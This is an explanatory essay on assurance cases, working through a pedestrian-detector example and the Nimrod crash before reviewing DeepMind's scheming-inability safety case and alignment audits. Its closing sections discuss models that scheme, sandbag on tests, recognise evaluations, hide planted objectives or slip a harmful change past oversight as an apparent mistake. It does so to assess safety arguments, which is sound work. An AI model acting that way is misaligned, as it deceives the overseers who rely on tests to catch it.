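A supplier that can't support its claim may be able to support a weaker one. The simplest way is to claim lower reliability, as at Sizewell B, where doubts about development led to a tenfold cut in the claimed reliability. A claim of 1 in 500 would need about half as many clean trials as a claim of 1 in 1,000, but the car's safety case would have to show that it can tolerate twice as many misses.

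The supplier can also restrict the operating conditions. In the earlier example, the network missed 2% of pedestrians on rainy nights and 0.05% in other conditions, and 10% of the pedestrians the car met were out on rainy nights. If the car switches the detector off on rainy nights, the miss rate falls to 0.05%, half the claimed limit.

The car then has to recognize rainy nights. If the supplier assumes that the car misses every pedestrian on a rainy night it fails to recognize, it must recognize the conditions for more than 99.5% of the pedestrians it meets on rainy nights. If the supplier can defend the measured miss rate of 2%, recognizing the conditions for about 76% of those pedestrians is enough. Evidence about excluded conditions therefore remains valuable, because the car will sometimes enter them by mistake.

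Narrowing the claim makes the detector easier to approve, but pedestrians still cross the road on rainy nights, and the driver now has to see them without the detector's help. Someone must show that the driver will know the detector is off and will react in time. If that is as hard to prove as the original claim, the restriction has only moved the difficulty to another part of the car's safety case.

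Kläs and colleagues calculate how restrictions and warnings change what a test must demonstrate. Their stop-sign component is allowed to fail without warning on at most 0.2% of signs. Each row of the table below keeps the allowances from the rows above it.

| Addition to the calculation | Failure rate the test must demonstrate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0020 |
| Use outside the tested conditions | 0.0015 |
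| Warnings that catch at least 30% of failures | 0.0021 |
| A satellite-position check that the car is still in Germany | 0.0025 |
| Label errors at a rate of 0.001 | 0.0015 |

The warnings in this example caught 85 of about 200 failures, or 42%, and the 30% is a cautious lower limit at 99.99% confidence. A warning helps only if the car responds to it, perhaps by slowing down, handing over to the driver or switching to a simpler algorithm. The formula also doesn't account for false alarms, so a component that issued a warning on every image would be useless even though it caught 100% of its failures.

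Kläs and colleagues give the position check a number in the argument because designers can estimate how often a car leaves Germany and how often the check will detect this. They also recommend more advanced methods, which compare an image with the tested ones, but advise against giving these methods a number. Nobody has a representative collection of all the images outside the intended conditions, so the share these methods catch can't be measured.

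### Changing the architecture

A second leg, such as the track trials, adds evidence about the same detector, whereas a backup can keep the car safe when the detector fails. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) similarly distinguishes arguments that use several sources of evidence for one claim from arguments in which any one of several claims, such as a claim about an effective fallback, is enough to support the conclusion.

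Suppose the car also has radar, and it brakes if either the camera detector or the radar reports a pedestrian. If the radar catches 90% of the pedestrians the camera detector misses, the detector can miss 1 in 100 and the pair will still miss only 1 in 1,000. The supplier could then support its part of the claim with about 300 clean trials instead of 3,000. In a related step called ASIL decomposition, ISO 26262 lets developers build redundant elements at lower integrity levels than the whole function requires, provided the elements are sufficiently independent.

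The radar's 90% detection rate has to hold for the pedestrians the camera misses. If the camera misses 1 in 100 pedestrians and the radar catches only 60% of those, perhaps because parked vans hide people from both sensors, the two together miss 4 in 1,000, even if the radar catches 90% of pedestrians overall. To measure the radar's performance on 100 camera misses, the car maker would need about 10,000 encounters, so the work saved on the detector would be needed to test the combination.

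A simpler safeguard may be easier to justify. The car could have a short, hand-written rule that makes it brake for any solid object in its path within stopping distance. Engineers could inspect the rule, and they wouldn't have to define what counts as a pedestrian. The drawback is that the car would also brake for cardboard boxes. The rule also wouldn't help with someone about to step off the curb, so it would reduce the burden of proof only for the accidents it can prevent.

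The safeguard also needs its own argument. SMIRK's safety cage greatly reduced false positives but raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 meters from 0.18% to 3.2%. Bloomfield and colleagues' templates for autonomous systems include a monitor with separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behavior. They also include defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the guards are adequate together.

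Kläs and colleagues accept that architecture can make a learned component less critical, but they find that removing it from the safety-critical path altogether is often hardly possible. A new architecture with a backup is therefore worthwhile when the claims about the backup and its independence are easier to prove than the claim they replace. A second neural network trained on the same images would rarely meet that condition.

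### Updating confidence in use

The supplier could also release the detector in stages and gather evidence from each. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues propose a way to update confidence during operation using subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. They attach a safety performance indicator to a claim. The indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold signals that the claim may be violated.

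In their cone-detection example, a frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every 10 frames, the monitor forms an opinion from the successes and violations, then updates the claim in two steps:

1. It combines the new evidence with the existing opinion, which reduces uncertainty.
2. It moves some belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the latest 10 frames.

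With 8 successes and 2 violations, the opinion about the 10 frames has belief 8/12, disbelief 2/12 and uncertainty 2/12. The network's earlier test on 2,440 cones gave a belief of 0.956. The first step alone would barely change that figure, but if the second step moves one-sixth of the belief to disbelief, belief falls to about 0.80. Returning to 0.95 would then take about 7,500 frames without a violation, or fewer if the designers start with more uncertainty, as Herd and colleagues do.

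They tried the method in a driving simulator. Belief fell in a scenario where the network missed cones and rose in one without violations. In a short night scenario, much of the uncertainty remained because there were few observations. These runs show that the update behaves as designed, but they don't test whether the resulting confidence predicts safety, and there is no comparison with a simpler alarm.

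A reviewer should also notice that the published procedure counts a frame with no cones in range as a success, so driving along an empty road would increase confidence in the cone detector. A monitor for the pedestrian detector should count only frames or encounters with a pedestrian.

A real car also lacks the simulator's perfect knowledge of what is in the scene. A monitor might flag a pedestrian who disappears from the network's output for a few frames and then returns, but not one the network never detects. Other sensors, or people reviewing recorded video, could find some of these missed pedestrians. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on accurate data and well-chosen thresholds, and assumes that separate groups of frames are independent, which neighboring groups often aren't.

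They suggest using the method in simulation, pilot deployments and shadow mode, in which a component runs in a real car without controlling it. Shadow mode suits the detector well because a human driver does all the braking while the supplier compares the network's output with what happened. However, it does not show how drivers will behave once they begin to rely on the system.

Before the network controls any brakes, the supplier needs to show that the first stage is acceptable even if the network is much worse than hoped. Suppose 100 cars each meet 2 pedestrians a day for whom they must brake, giving 3,000 encounters in 15 days. If the verification images leaked and the true miss rate is 1 in 20, the network would miss 10 people a day. A monitor that detects 1 miss in 10 would raise its first alarm after an average of 10 misses.

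If a trained safety driver prevents 99 of every 100 collisions, the expected number before the first alarm is 0.1. Without the driver, it could be as high as 10. Data collected on day 15 can't justify that exposure on day 1, so the supplier has to justify each stage with evidence and safeguards it already has.

Good results can then justify a larger stage under the same conditions. They are weaker evidence under other conditions, and *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) allows no transfer of evidence between deployments. That rule would make the supplier start again in every town. A more practical rule would let the supplier reuse results if it can show that the new town has similar streets, weather and pedestrians, and that the cars run the same network.

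## Deciding whether the remaining doubt is acceptable

Suppose the supplier has written a proper definition of a pedestrian, fixed the labels and passed a new test. Some doubts will remain that nobody can remove with reasonable effort, and the car maker has to decide whether to use the detector anyway. The assessor has a list of these doubts, but she still needs a rule for deciding which ones should block approval.

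### What an open doubt does to the argument

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) lets a reviewer attach a doubt to any part of an argument, even a doubt as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Until somebody investigates the doubt, the affected claim and every claim above it, including the top-level claim, count as "unsupported", a third value alongside true and false.

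If the assessor notes that verification images may have leaked but doesn't address the doubt, the detector's top-level claim is unsupported. The rule concerns whether the argument is complete, so the confidence she has calculated for the claim doesn't change this.

An investigation can end in three ways:

- She refutes the doubt, for example by finding server logs that rule out a leak. The argument then stands as it did before, and the record remains as commentary for later reviewers with the same worry.
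- She sustains the doubt because the leak happened. The claim stays unsupported until engineers change the argument or the detector.
- Somebody accepts the doubt as a residual risk and explains in writing why the risk is tolerable.

A sustained doubt normally makes the claim unsupported rather than false, since a leak would undermine the claim without refuting it.

Acceptance is the weak point in this scheme. Once somebody accepts a doubt, the logic treats it as false, as if it had been refuted. A 10% doubt that a manager has accepted therefore doesn't block the case, even though a 1% doubt that nobody has examined does. Bloomfield and colleagues require the written justification to consider both likelihood and impact, but software can only check that the doubt is marked as accepted. Accepting a doubt is also the quickest way to close the case when a deadline is near.

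Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a doubt should raise confidence or only restore it. Bayes' rule suggests that the answer depends on whether the original confidence figure already allowed for the doubt. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in a claim, after allowing for a 10% chance that an investigation will find a problem and reduce her confidence to 50%. If the investigation finds nothing, her confidence should rise to (0.9 − 0.1 × 0.5) / 0.9, or about 94%. If she had never thought of the problem, her 90% was probably too high, and refuting the doubt only helps to justify that figure.

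### Kinds of residual doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish three kinds of residual doubt, and Barrett and colleagues tentatively propose a fourth, contextual doubt.

| Kind | What is in doubt | Example for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness | Whether the sub-claims leave a gap below the claim | Dirt on the lens may cause misses that no sub-claim covers. |
| Evidential | Small, systematic weaknesses in a type of evidence | Label checkers may overlook the same kind of error in every batch. |
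| Interior | Whether a logically valid step really applies here | The conversion from frames to pedestrians may not suit crowded streets. |
| Contextual | Conditions outside the developer's control | People may start using a new kind of scooter. |

If a claim with a valid argument is false, at least one doubt of the first three kinds must be true. The probability that the claim is false is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities of those doubts, provided that the assessor has identified all of them.

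Evidential doubts need their own entry because they are easy to overlook. An assessor might lower her confidence slightly for each batch of labels and never notice that the same weakness affects 50 batches.

Interior doubts need the most caution. If the explanation for a step is merely unconvincing, the supplier should write a better one, and sometimes the assessor can accept the doubt. If she suspects the step is wrong, Bloomfield and Rushby don't allow her to call the doubt residual. An error in the conversion from frames to pedestrians, for example, could hide a miss rate fifty times the claimed limit.

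Contextual doubt overlaps with the other kinds. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a deductiveness doubt is that a system built to withstand two faults might meet a third, which also depends on the environment. The separate label is still useful because it identifies the doubts that more development work can't remove. The car maker has to watch for those after release.

### Counting resolved doubts

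Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed a simple score for summarizing progress in eliminative argumentation. It is named after Francis Bacon, who in 1620 recommended establishing a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that a Baconian score of x|y means people have identified y defeaters and resolved x of them.

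A case with a score of 9|10 can be much worse than one with 5|10. Suppose reviewers of the first case have resolved nine doubts about things like inconsistent file names. The tenth doubt is about a possible leak, which has a 10% chance of being real and would mean a miss rate of 1 in 20 if it is. That doubt alone adds 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005, to the expected miss rate, which is five times the claimed limit.

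In the second case, each of the five open doubts concerns a type of scene that involves 1 in 100,000 pedestrians. Even if the detector missed every pedestrian in all five types, its miss rate would rise by only 0.00005. The open doubts in the case with the better score carry a hundred times as much expected harm.

A team can also raise its score from 9|10 to 99|100 by inventing 90 trivial doubts and resolving them. Gohar and colleagues warn about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and want teams to record a reason and severity for each defeater. A reviewer who finds five new doubts lowers the score from 5|5 to 5|10, even though the team now knows more about its detector. In their 2020 manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby say that confidence should depend on the severity of the defeaters as well as their number.

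Defenders of the score can reply that 9|10 was never meant to be read as 90%. The method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved doubt should add. On this view, the score tracks progress within a single case, and anyone who sees 9|10 should ask about the tenth doubt. This defense is reasonable, but it means nobody should use the score as a threshold for approval.

Searching for doubts has better support than counting them. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* welcomes the "harsh, cold light" that eliminative argumentation brought to the company's GSN diagrams. The paper is a vendor's account of its own work and doesn't show that the resulting products had fewer failures.

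### Which doubts to investigate first

A team rarely has time to investigate every doubt at once. Barrett and colleagues recommend starting with doubts about reasoning steps, because these can invalidate the argument. Next come the doubts that would force the largest changes if sustained, since those changes could waste work already done elsewhere. For the rest, they calculate a priority score:

(probability that the doubt is sustained + gain in confidence if it is refuted) / effort

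All three inputs range from 0 to 1, and a team can give them different weights. Barrett and colleagues also suggest scheduling work around scarce experts or computing facilities.

They apply the score to two doubts from their cyber-misuse case. The first is that monitoring might not detect a novel attack within a day, as claimed, because such attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks. This doubt scores 1.38, based on a probability of 0.75, a gain of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6. The second is that executives might not follow the shutdown protocol under commercial pressure, which scores 0.85. The team should therefore investigate the monitoring first.

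Because this formula adds probability and gain, it can rank doubts poorly. For the detector, ruling out a leak would raise the product of the four confidences from 0.705 to 0.885, a gain of 0.18. If the leak has a probability of 0.3 and investigating it has an effort of 0.6, its score is 0.80. A suspected wrong date in a test report, with a probability of 0.9, a gain of 0.001 and an effort of 0.1, scores 9.0. If the formula multiplied probability by gain instead, the leak would score 0.09 and the date 0.009, reversing the order.

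Barrett and colleagues recognize that the weights strongly affect the result and recommend testing different ones. However, the formula leaves out how much harm would follow if a doubt proved correct, so a doubt about a scratched bumper can reduce confidence as much as a doubt about a death.

### A procedure for accepting a doubt

Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment for each residual doubt, but Barrett and colleagues point out that it doesn't appear to provide a method for one. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that experts do their best for now, and that it is enough to show a risk is well below an agreed threshold. The following five steps combine their requirements with Gohar and colleagues' advice on records, using the example of a doubt about people who carry large objects, such as mattresses.

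1. **State the doubt.** It should be specific enough for someone to investigate: "The detector may miss people carrying large objects, because the verification images show only 12 of them."
2. **Estimate its consequence and likelihood, and record the assumptions.** Street footage suggests that 1 in 20,000 pedestrians carries such an object. If the detector missed all of them, the miss rate would rise by 0.00005, or 5% of the claimed limit.
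3. **Add it to similar doubts.** Five doubts of this size could use a quarter of the limit, and 20 could use all of it.
4. **Name the person who accepts it.** She should have the authority to refuse, and her reasons should appear beside her name. The project manager whose launch depends on the answer is a bad choice.
5. **Set the conditions for reopening it.** These might include a share above 1 in 10,000 in later footage, a missed person with a large object, retraining of the network or sales in a new country. A review date covers changes that nobody thought to list.

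For the third step, Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual risks into three levels. A significant risk exceeds the threshold for concern on its own, so the team must eliminate or reduce it. A minor risk is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. Negligible risks stay below the threshold even in large numbers.

Their example of a minor risk comes from static analysis, in which software examines code without running it and raises alarms for people to review. They write of such risks that "10 might be acceptable, but not 100". If each alarm that a reviewer dismisses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a real fault, the chance that at least one is real is at most 1% for ten dismissed alarms and at most 10% for a hundred.

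Doubts about learned vision systems add up in a similar way. Each reason for misreading a scene may be rare, but together they can make failures common. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a harmless case, in which the system misreads one frame but reads the frames before and after it correctly. The detector's assessor therefore needs to know how long each type of error lasts as well as how often it occurs.

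### What the person accepting the risk should see

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that an assessor finish with a "sentencing statement". In it, she declares the system adequately safe or unsafe, or says the case is insufficient to judge. She also explains why others should trust her conclusion, including how she explored doubts, what evidence could prove the case wrong and how she dealt with her own biases. The evidence that could prove the case wrong is a good basis for setting the conditions for reopening the decision.

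Executives may lack the technical background to read the case. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving them a diagram that shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the quantified confidence. A short text can explain the diagram. Barrett and colleagues also prefer negative framing, so they would report a 10% chance that the detector misses too many people rather than a 90% chance that it is good enough. They cite medical research in which describing a drug's risks positively made patients more likely to accept treatment.

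A diagram helps in comparing parts of a case, but it can show a specific danger as only a slightly paler shade of green. The person accepting the risk should also read a written description of each minor doubt, such as "the detector may miss people carrying mattresses", without having to find it in an appendix.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military reconnaissance plane, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review of the loss, and much of his report, published in October 2009, concerns the plane's safety case.

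BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the work ran from 2001 to 2005, when the aircraft was already in service, and cost £400,000.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the summary of findings in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. These groups overlap, so together they make up less than 70% of the hazards. Nobody had properly assessed Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire hazard involving a hot-air duct, which was in both groups.

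At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that the work was finished and could be signed off. The wing commander who signed off the case had "failed to check carefully", as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* records that the review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case had missed the key dangers, and Haddon-Cave blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism. He held BAE Systems substantially responsible for the failure and QinetiQ partly responsible. He also criticized the wider organization, where commercial pressure for savings conflicted with operational needs, airworthiness management had become a part-time duty, and technical skills had been lost.

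BAE Systems replied that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Even if that is right, it doesn't answer the criticism of the safety case, because people treated the work as complete while a catastrophic hazard was still open.

Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, a single open hazard would have left the top-level claim unsupported. That might have helped, but the Nimrod documents already contained the word "Open". The people who relied on the case needed to read the list and ask about its worst entries. Counting closed hazards would have been a poor substitute, because a case with 100 hazards and only H73 still open would have scored 99|100.

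QinetiQ, the independent adviser, was not enough of a safeguard either, because it received the same misleading account of the work as the project team. An assessor who signs for the detector should therefore examine some of the evidence herself. The London Review of Books article compares the Nimrod case with a butcher's food-safety plan, in which the butcher claimed to cool meat at a physically impossible speed. The inspectors didn't notice, although they could have found the error by reading the document.

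A reopening condition might also have helped. In November 2004, a duct of the same type ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which Aerossurance says should have been a "wake up call". If the record for H73 had listed such a rupture as a reason to reconsider the hazard, somebody would have had a specific duty to do so, though nobody can know whether that would have saved XV230.

Haddon-Cave's wider complaint was about "paper safety", a culture of producing safety documents without improving safety. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports that he proposed replacing safety cases with "Risk Cases" that would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. That brevity conflicts somewhat with the advice to record every doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby's software partly solves this by letting reviewers hide resolved doubts and bring them back when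 needed, but open doubts should stay on the first page.

### Doubts whose likelihood nobody can estimate

The second step of the procedure sometimes fails, as Barrett and colleagues found when they tried to assess the doubt about monitoring in their cyber-misuse case. The case relies on monitoring because developers can't test a model in advance for attacks that nobody has imagined. To accept a doubt about the monitoring, experts would have to estimate how often such attacks will escape detection and how much damage they will do, and these estimates are unreliable because the attacks are novel.

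Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, which means arguing that the system can absorb a failure and recover from it, whatever the cause. The argument then depends less on how likely the failure is and more on its consequences. The detector's assessor can't list every strange scene in which the network might fail, but she can ask what the car does when it does. If the car travels slowly and has a separate rule for braking before solid objects, those measures can limit the harm even if she doesn't know what caused the failure.

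She can also work out how small the unknown probability would have to be. Let q be the probability that the doubt is true, H the net harm of using the detector if it is true, and B the net benefit if it isn't. On average, using the detector does more good than harm only if

q < B / (B + H).

If the harm would be 999 times the benefit, q has to be below 1 in 1,000. Nobody needs to know the exact value of q, but someone must be able to justify the claim that it is below that limit. If the best available evidence is 200 trials without a failure, there are far too few trials to support that claim.

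The case for refusing deployment by default is that not knowing a probability isn't evidence that it is low. Refusing by default also gives the supplier a reason to investigate. The main objection is that some doubt of this kind always remains, so a strict rule would prohibit every new system. Refusal can also lead to deaths if the detector would have prevented collisions that drivers now cause.

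Limiting deployment can make the remaining doubt more acceptable, depending on the kind of limit. Cutting the fleet from 10,000 cars to 100 divides both the harm and the benefit by 100, so the threshold for q stays the same. The smaller fleet helps only if the car maker learns from it and can stop the deployment in time. A safety driver or a lower speed can reduce the harm more than the benefit, which makes a larger q tolerable.

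Refusal is therefore the better default when the harm could be very large or irreversible and no limit reliably contains it. Limited use is reasonable when the limit would hold even if the doubt proved justified, and people would notice the problem. A trial of the detector with safety drivers and video review could meet both conditions, but selling it to ordinary drivers with a warning in the manual would meet neither.

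In Barrett and colleagues' illustration, an executive either approves deployment or doesn't. A third option should be a limited approval with an end date. If nobody has produced enough evidence to renew the approval by then, the car maker switches the detector off.

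## Applying the methods to frontier AI models

A safety case for a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems, has the same parts as the pedestrian detector's, but it is much harder to say how much rigor each part needs. The detector has one job, and its supplier can say where and when it will do it. A frontier model has no such limits, since the same model may write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs on a company's network, and customers will find uses that its developer never considered.

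### Why integrity levels don't fit

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) keeps the usual condition that a safety case applies to a given context. Nobody can fully describe that context for a model released to the public.

Automotive engineers derive an ASIL from three judgments: how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to the hazardous situation, and how easily somebody could still prevent the harm. For the detector, engineers can roughly estimate all three. For a general-purpose model, severity depends on what people connect the model to, exposure depends on uses that nobody has listed, and controllability depends partly on whether the people overseeing the model would notice a problem. The severity scale also doesn't distinguish a failure that could kill one person from one that could kill a thousand, because its highest class covers all fatal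 injuries.

The levels of rigor work by prescribing methods, and there is no accepted list of methods that would make a language model the equivalent of ASIL D. A developer who demanded the highest level for everything would therefore have no agreed set of methods to apply to the model.

### What the rules require in late 2026

The existing rules rely heavily on developers' descriptions of their own practices. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is the company's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and documents its protocols for managing catastrophic risks. It is also OpenAI's public summary for the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covers cybersecurity as well. Outsiders can usefully compare OpenAI's conduct with these descriptions, but that comparison can't show whether the described practices are rigorous enough.

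On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. According to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor and a board committee that oversees the audit reports. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, and does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's monitoring works as the company intended, even though nobody has agreed how much misbehavior the monitoring should catch.

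Several proposals would go further. In July, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for a standards body modeled on the one that polices Wall Street brokers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and that passing could later become a condition of selling in the United States. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements based on a model's capabilities. Grading by capability would probably suit frontier models better than grading by function, because a developer can test for a dangerous ability without knowing every use. Someone would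 still have to decide how much evidence each grade requires.

### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top-level claim is that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. Arguing from inability avoids the harder problem of proving that the model's goals are good. The argument has two branches:

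1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and the circumstances in which it is running.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, as its results on proxy tasks indicate.

DeepMind bases the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. It reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same.

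The second branch resembles a two-legged argument because it holds if the model lacks either ability. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the model lacks the necessary stealth and 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness. (These figures and the detection rates below are invented.) If her doubts are independent, she can be 96% confident that it lacks at least one.

But a model might deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and this could spoil both sets of results. If half of each doubt comes from that possibility, her confidence falls to

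1 − (0.1 + 0.9 × (0.1 / 0.9)²) = 0.89.

If she is also 70% confident in the first branch, independently of the second, her confidence in the whole argument is about 62%. The shared doubt is a particular problem here because a model that sandbags has probably recognized the test, so it has some of the awareness that its low score seems to rule out.

### How outsiders reviewed it

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues assessed this argument using Assurance 2.0 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026). Six people each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top-level claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

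Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns, to reduce the risk of groupthink. Two of them then each searched one branch of the argument for defeaters and criticized the other's work. The team also imagined ways the model could cause harm, weighed the test evidence and built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against parts of the original.

Many of the reviewers' objections concern missing definitions. DeepMind's paper doesn't define severe harm or specify whether the claim covers only the language model or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it. The case applies to "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The scope of deployment affects the exposure, and therefore how much rigor the case needs. Guided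 by the three ASIL questions, the reviewers judged that the risk pointed toward high criticality.

The paper also doesn't say when the case would stop being valid. A detector's supplier has no reason to make the detector miss more people, but AI developers deliberately improve situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth because these make a model more useful. A safety case based on inability therefore needs a list of observations that would invalidate it, like the reopening conditions for an accepted doubt.

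The reviewers also found many departures from the rules of Claims, Arguments, Evidence, including an either-or argument, but these objections matter less. Bloomfield helped create that framework, and DeepMind hadn't said it would follow the rules. An either-or argument can be valid, whereas a missing definition of severe harm is a problem under any method.

### The reviewers' counterexamples

The reviewers challenged the first branch by looking for severe harm that required no exceptional stealth. In two such cases, a single bad change got past ordinary controls. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost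 more than $460 million.

The reviewers set their own threshold for severe harm at $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. Of the two examples, only the CrowdStrike outage meets it; the Knight Capital trading loss was too small. Neither would probably meet DeepMind's description of severe harm as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Both events were also accidents, so nobody had to hide an intention.

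The CrowdStrike outage is still a serious counterexample to the idea that default oversight prevents people from causing severe harm. A scheming model might need to make only one harmful change that looks like an honest mistake, which is much less demanding than long-term concealment. DeepMind could answer by defining severe harm more narrowly or by describing controls that would stop such a change. The reviewers found neither in the paper. They described its support for the oversight premise as an intuitive analogy, although DeepMind had labeled it "threat modelling and examples".

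### Moderate and weak support

For the second branch, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They used verbal grades instead of publishing likelihood ratios because the inputs were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

| Ability | Narrow claim about the tests | Claim about deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Moderate support that the model doesn't robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Weak support that it lacks such stealth in real use |
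| Situational awareness | Moderate support that it doesn't reliably show the specific behaviors tested | Weak support that it lacks basic awareness in real use |

The support weakens between the two columns for the same reason that a frame score can fail to establish a pedestrian miss rate. Gemini might have better tools and more accumulated context in deployment than in the tests, and a test can't show that an ability is absent if the model is withholding it.

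The two reviewers who did this weighing found the exercise valuable but its results not directly useful. This is consistent with the modest case for quantifying confidence.

### The case against product evidence alone

The reviewers expand on the problems with the tests in one counter-case and challenge the reliance on human oversight in another. They point out that AI systems can work faster than employees and produce more than people can realistically check. Copies of a model may also make the same mistake at the same time, which is less likely with a group of employees.

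The third counter-case is the most relevant to weak development rigor. The reviewers argue that capability tests alone can't justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm, because the tests show only how a model behaved at one time. A developer would also need evidence about the process and the organization behind the model. They cite aviation, cars, nuclear power and medical devices, where product testing is never considered enough on its own.

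The appeal to other industries is open to McDermid's objection that the required processes may not reduce failures. The stronger reason, which also applied to the detector's test report, is that an assessor needs to know that DeepMind tested the version it deployed, that the tasks hadn't entered the training data, and that the testers tried hard to draw out the model's abilities. DeepMind made its evaluations open source, so outsiders can examine the tasks, but they can't tell from the tasks alone how carefully DeepMind ran the evaluations.

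The severity of the verdict depends on the purpose of DeepMind's safety case. The reviewers couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had published it as exploratory research. They applied the standard for a deployment decision, and they say the gaps reflect the state of the field rather than a failing unique to DeepMind. They also praise the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and some of its own weaknesses. Their main text reports no response from DeepMind. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it.

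### How often an assessment detects a misaligned model

As models improve, it becomes harder to argue that they are safe because they are unable to cause serious harm. Developers therefore also test for alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as people intend. An assessment that finds no problems is reassuring only if its detection rate (the probability that it would find a problem in a misaligned model) is high.

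Suppose that, before the assessment, there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous hidden goals, and that a model without such goals always passes. The table shows how much passing lowers that chance.

| Detection rate | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Remaining chance of dangerous goals |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 0.3% |
| 75% | 4 | 1.3% |
| 50% | 2 | 2.6% |
| 20% | 1.25 | 4.0% |

With a detection rate of 20%, the assessment has hardly changed anything.

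The detection rate may differ greatly between models. Suppose an assessment catches 90% of misaligned models that don't recognize a test but only 10% of those that do, and that the two kinds are equally common. The overall rate is 50%, but nine in ten of the misaligned models that pass can recognize the test, so a second assessment of the same type would catch few of them.

Researchers can estimate a detection rate by training models to have a known fault and asking other people to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an auditing game in which three of four teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. With only four teams, a standard 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 19% to 99%. To claim with 95% confidence that an assessment detects at least 95% of such models, researchers would need 59 detections in 59 independent attempts.

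Auditing games with human auditors are hard to repeat, because the auditors can't play again once they know the answer. *AuditBench* provides a set of models with different planted behaviors, so researchers can compare auditing tools on the same models. Its developers also train the models not to confess, since a model that admits its fault when asked is a poor stand-in for one that conceals it. A safety argument that extends results from planted faults to accidental ones still needs a side-claim to justify that step.

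*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) corrects for failures that audits miss. If an audit finds 10 failures and evaluators know that it detects one in five, they should estimate 50. If they don't know the detection rate, the audited alignment figure is only an upper limit on the system's true alignment. This limit applies to audits that add the failures they find to those already known. An audit that samples the hardest cases can make a system look worse than it is. The mathematics also allows for larger models to evade audits more often, with the audited figure staying level while true alignment keeps falling.

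Developers are beginning to state such limits themselves. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits in which an automated auditor tested models for four kinds of behavior across 16 constructed scenarios, repeating each audit twenty times. Another AI model graded the results from 1 to 10, and the developers counted grades of 7 or higher as violations. One reported rate came entirely from a single scenario, so the repetitions are not twenty independent pieces of evidence.

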